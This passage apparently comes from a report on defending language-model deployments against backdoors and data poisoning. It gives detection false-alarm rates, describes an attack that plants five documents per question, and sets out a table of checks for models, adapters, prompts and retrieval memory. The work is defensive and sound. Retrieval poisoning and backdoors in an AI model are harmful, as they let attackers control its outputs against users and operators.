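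That setting gave false alarms on 13.2% of ordinary questions, and a stricter one reduced this to 7.7%. When honest documents agreed on the answer, the balanced setting's false-alarm rate rose to 39.2%, because the method looks for agreement between documents. The attack in these tests planted five documents for each question and used no trigger. AgentPoison's records also share words, so TRACE might detect them, but the researchers didn't test this.

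### Checks for each kind of deployment

| What the operator runs | Before use | During use |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's model, unchanged | Confirm that the file matches the developer's release; measure how small a universal perturbation can control it | Check inputs from untrusted sources |
| A fine-tuned model or adapter from someone else | Compare its weights with several clean fine-tuned models; test its behaviour on likely triggers | Monitor its actions, since a clean result is weak evidence for a large model |
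| A frozen model with prompts or a connector from someone else | Run trigger inversion on the complete system, covering every label in use, and on clean systems for comparison | Repeat the test when the supplier changes its component |
| A retrieval system or an agent with memory | Record where each entry came from; check new entries whatever route they take | Check retrieved entries together; require approval for actions that are hard to undo |

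If a model file matches the one the developer released, nobody has changed the model since then, but it could still have a backdoor that entered through the developer's own training data, as in Hu and colleagues' pretraining study.

Many deployments need the checks from more than one row of the table. For example, a company might download a retriever that someone else has fine-tuned, connect it to an unmodified language model and let staff add documents. It would need to check the retriever's weights and the documents separately, because a clean result for one does not show that the other is clean.
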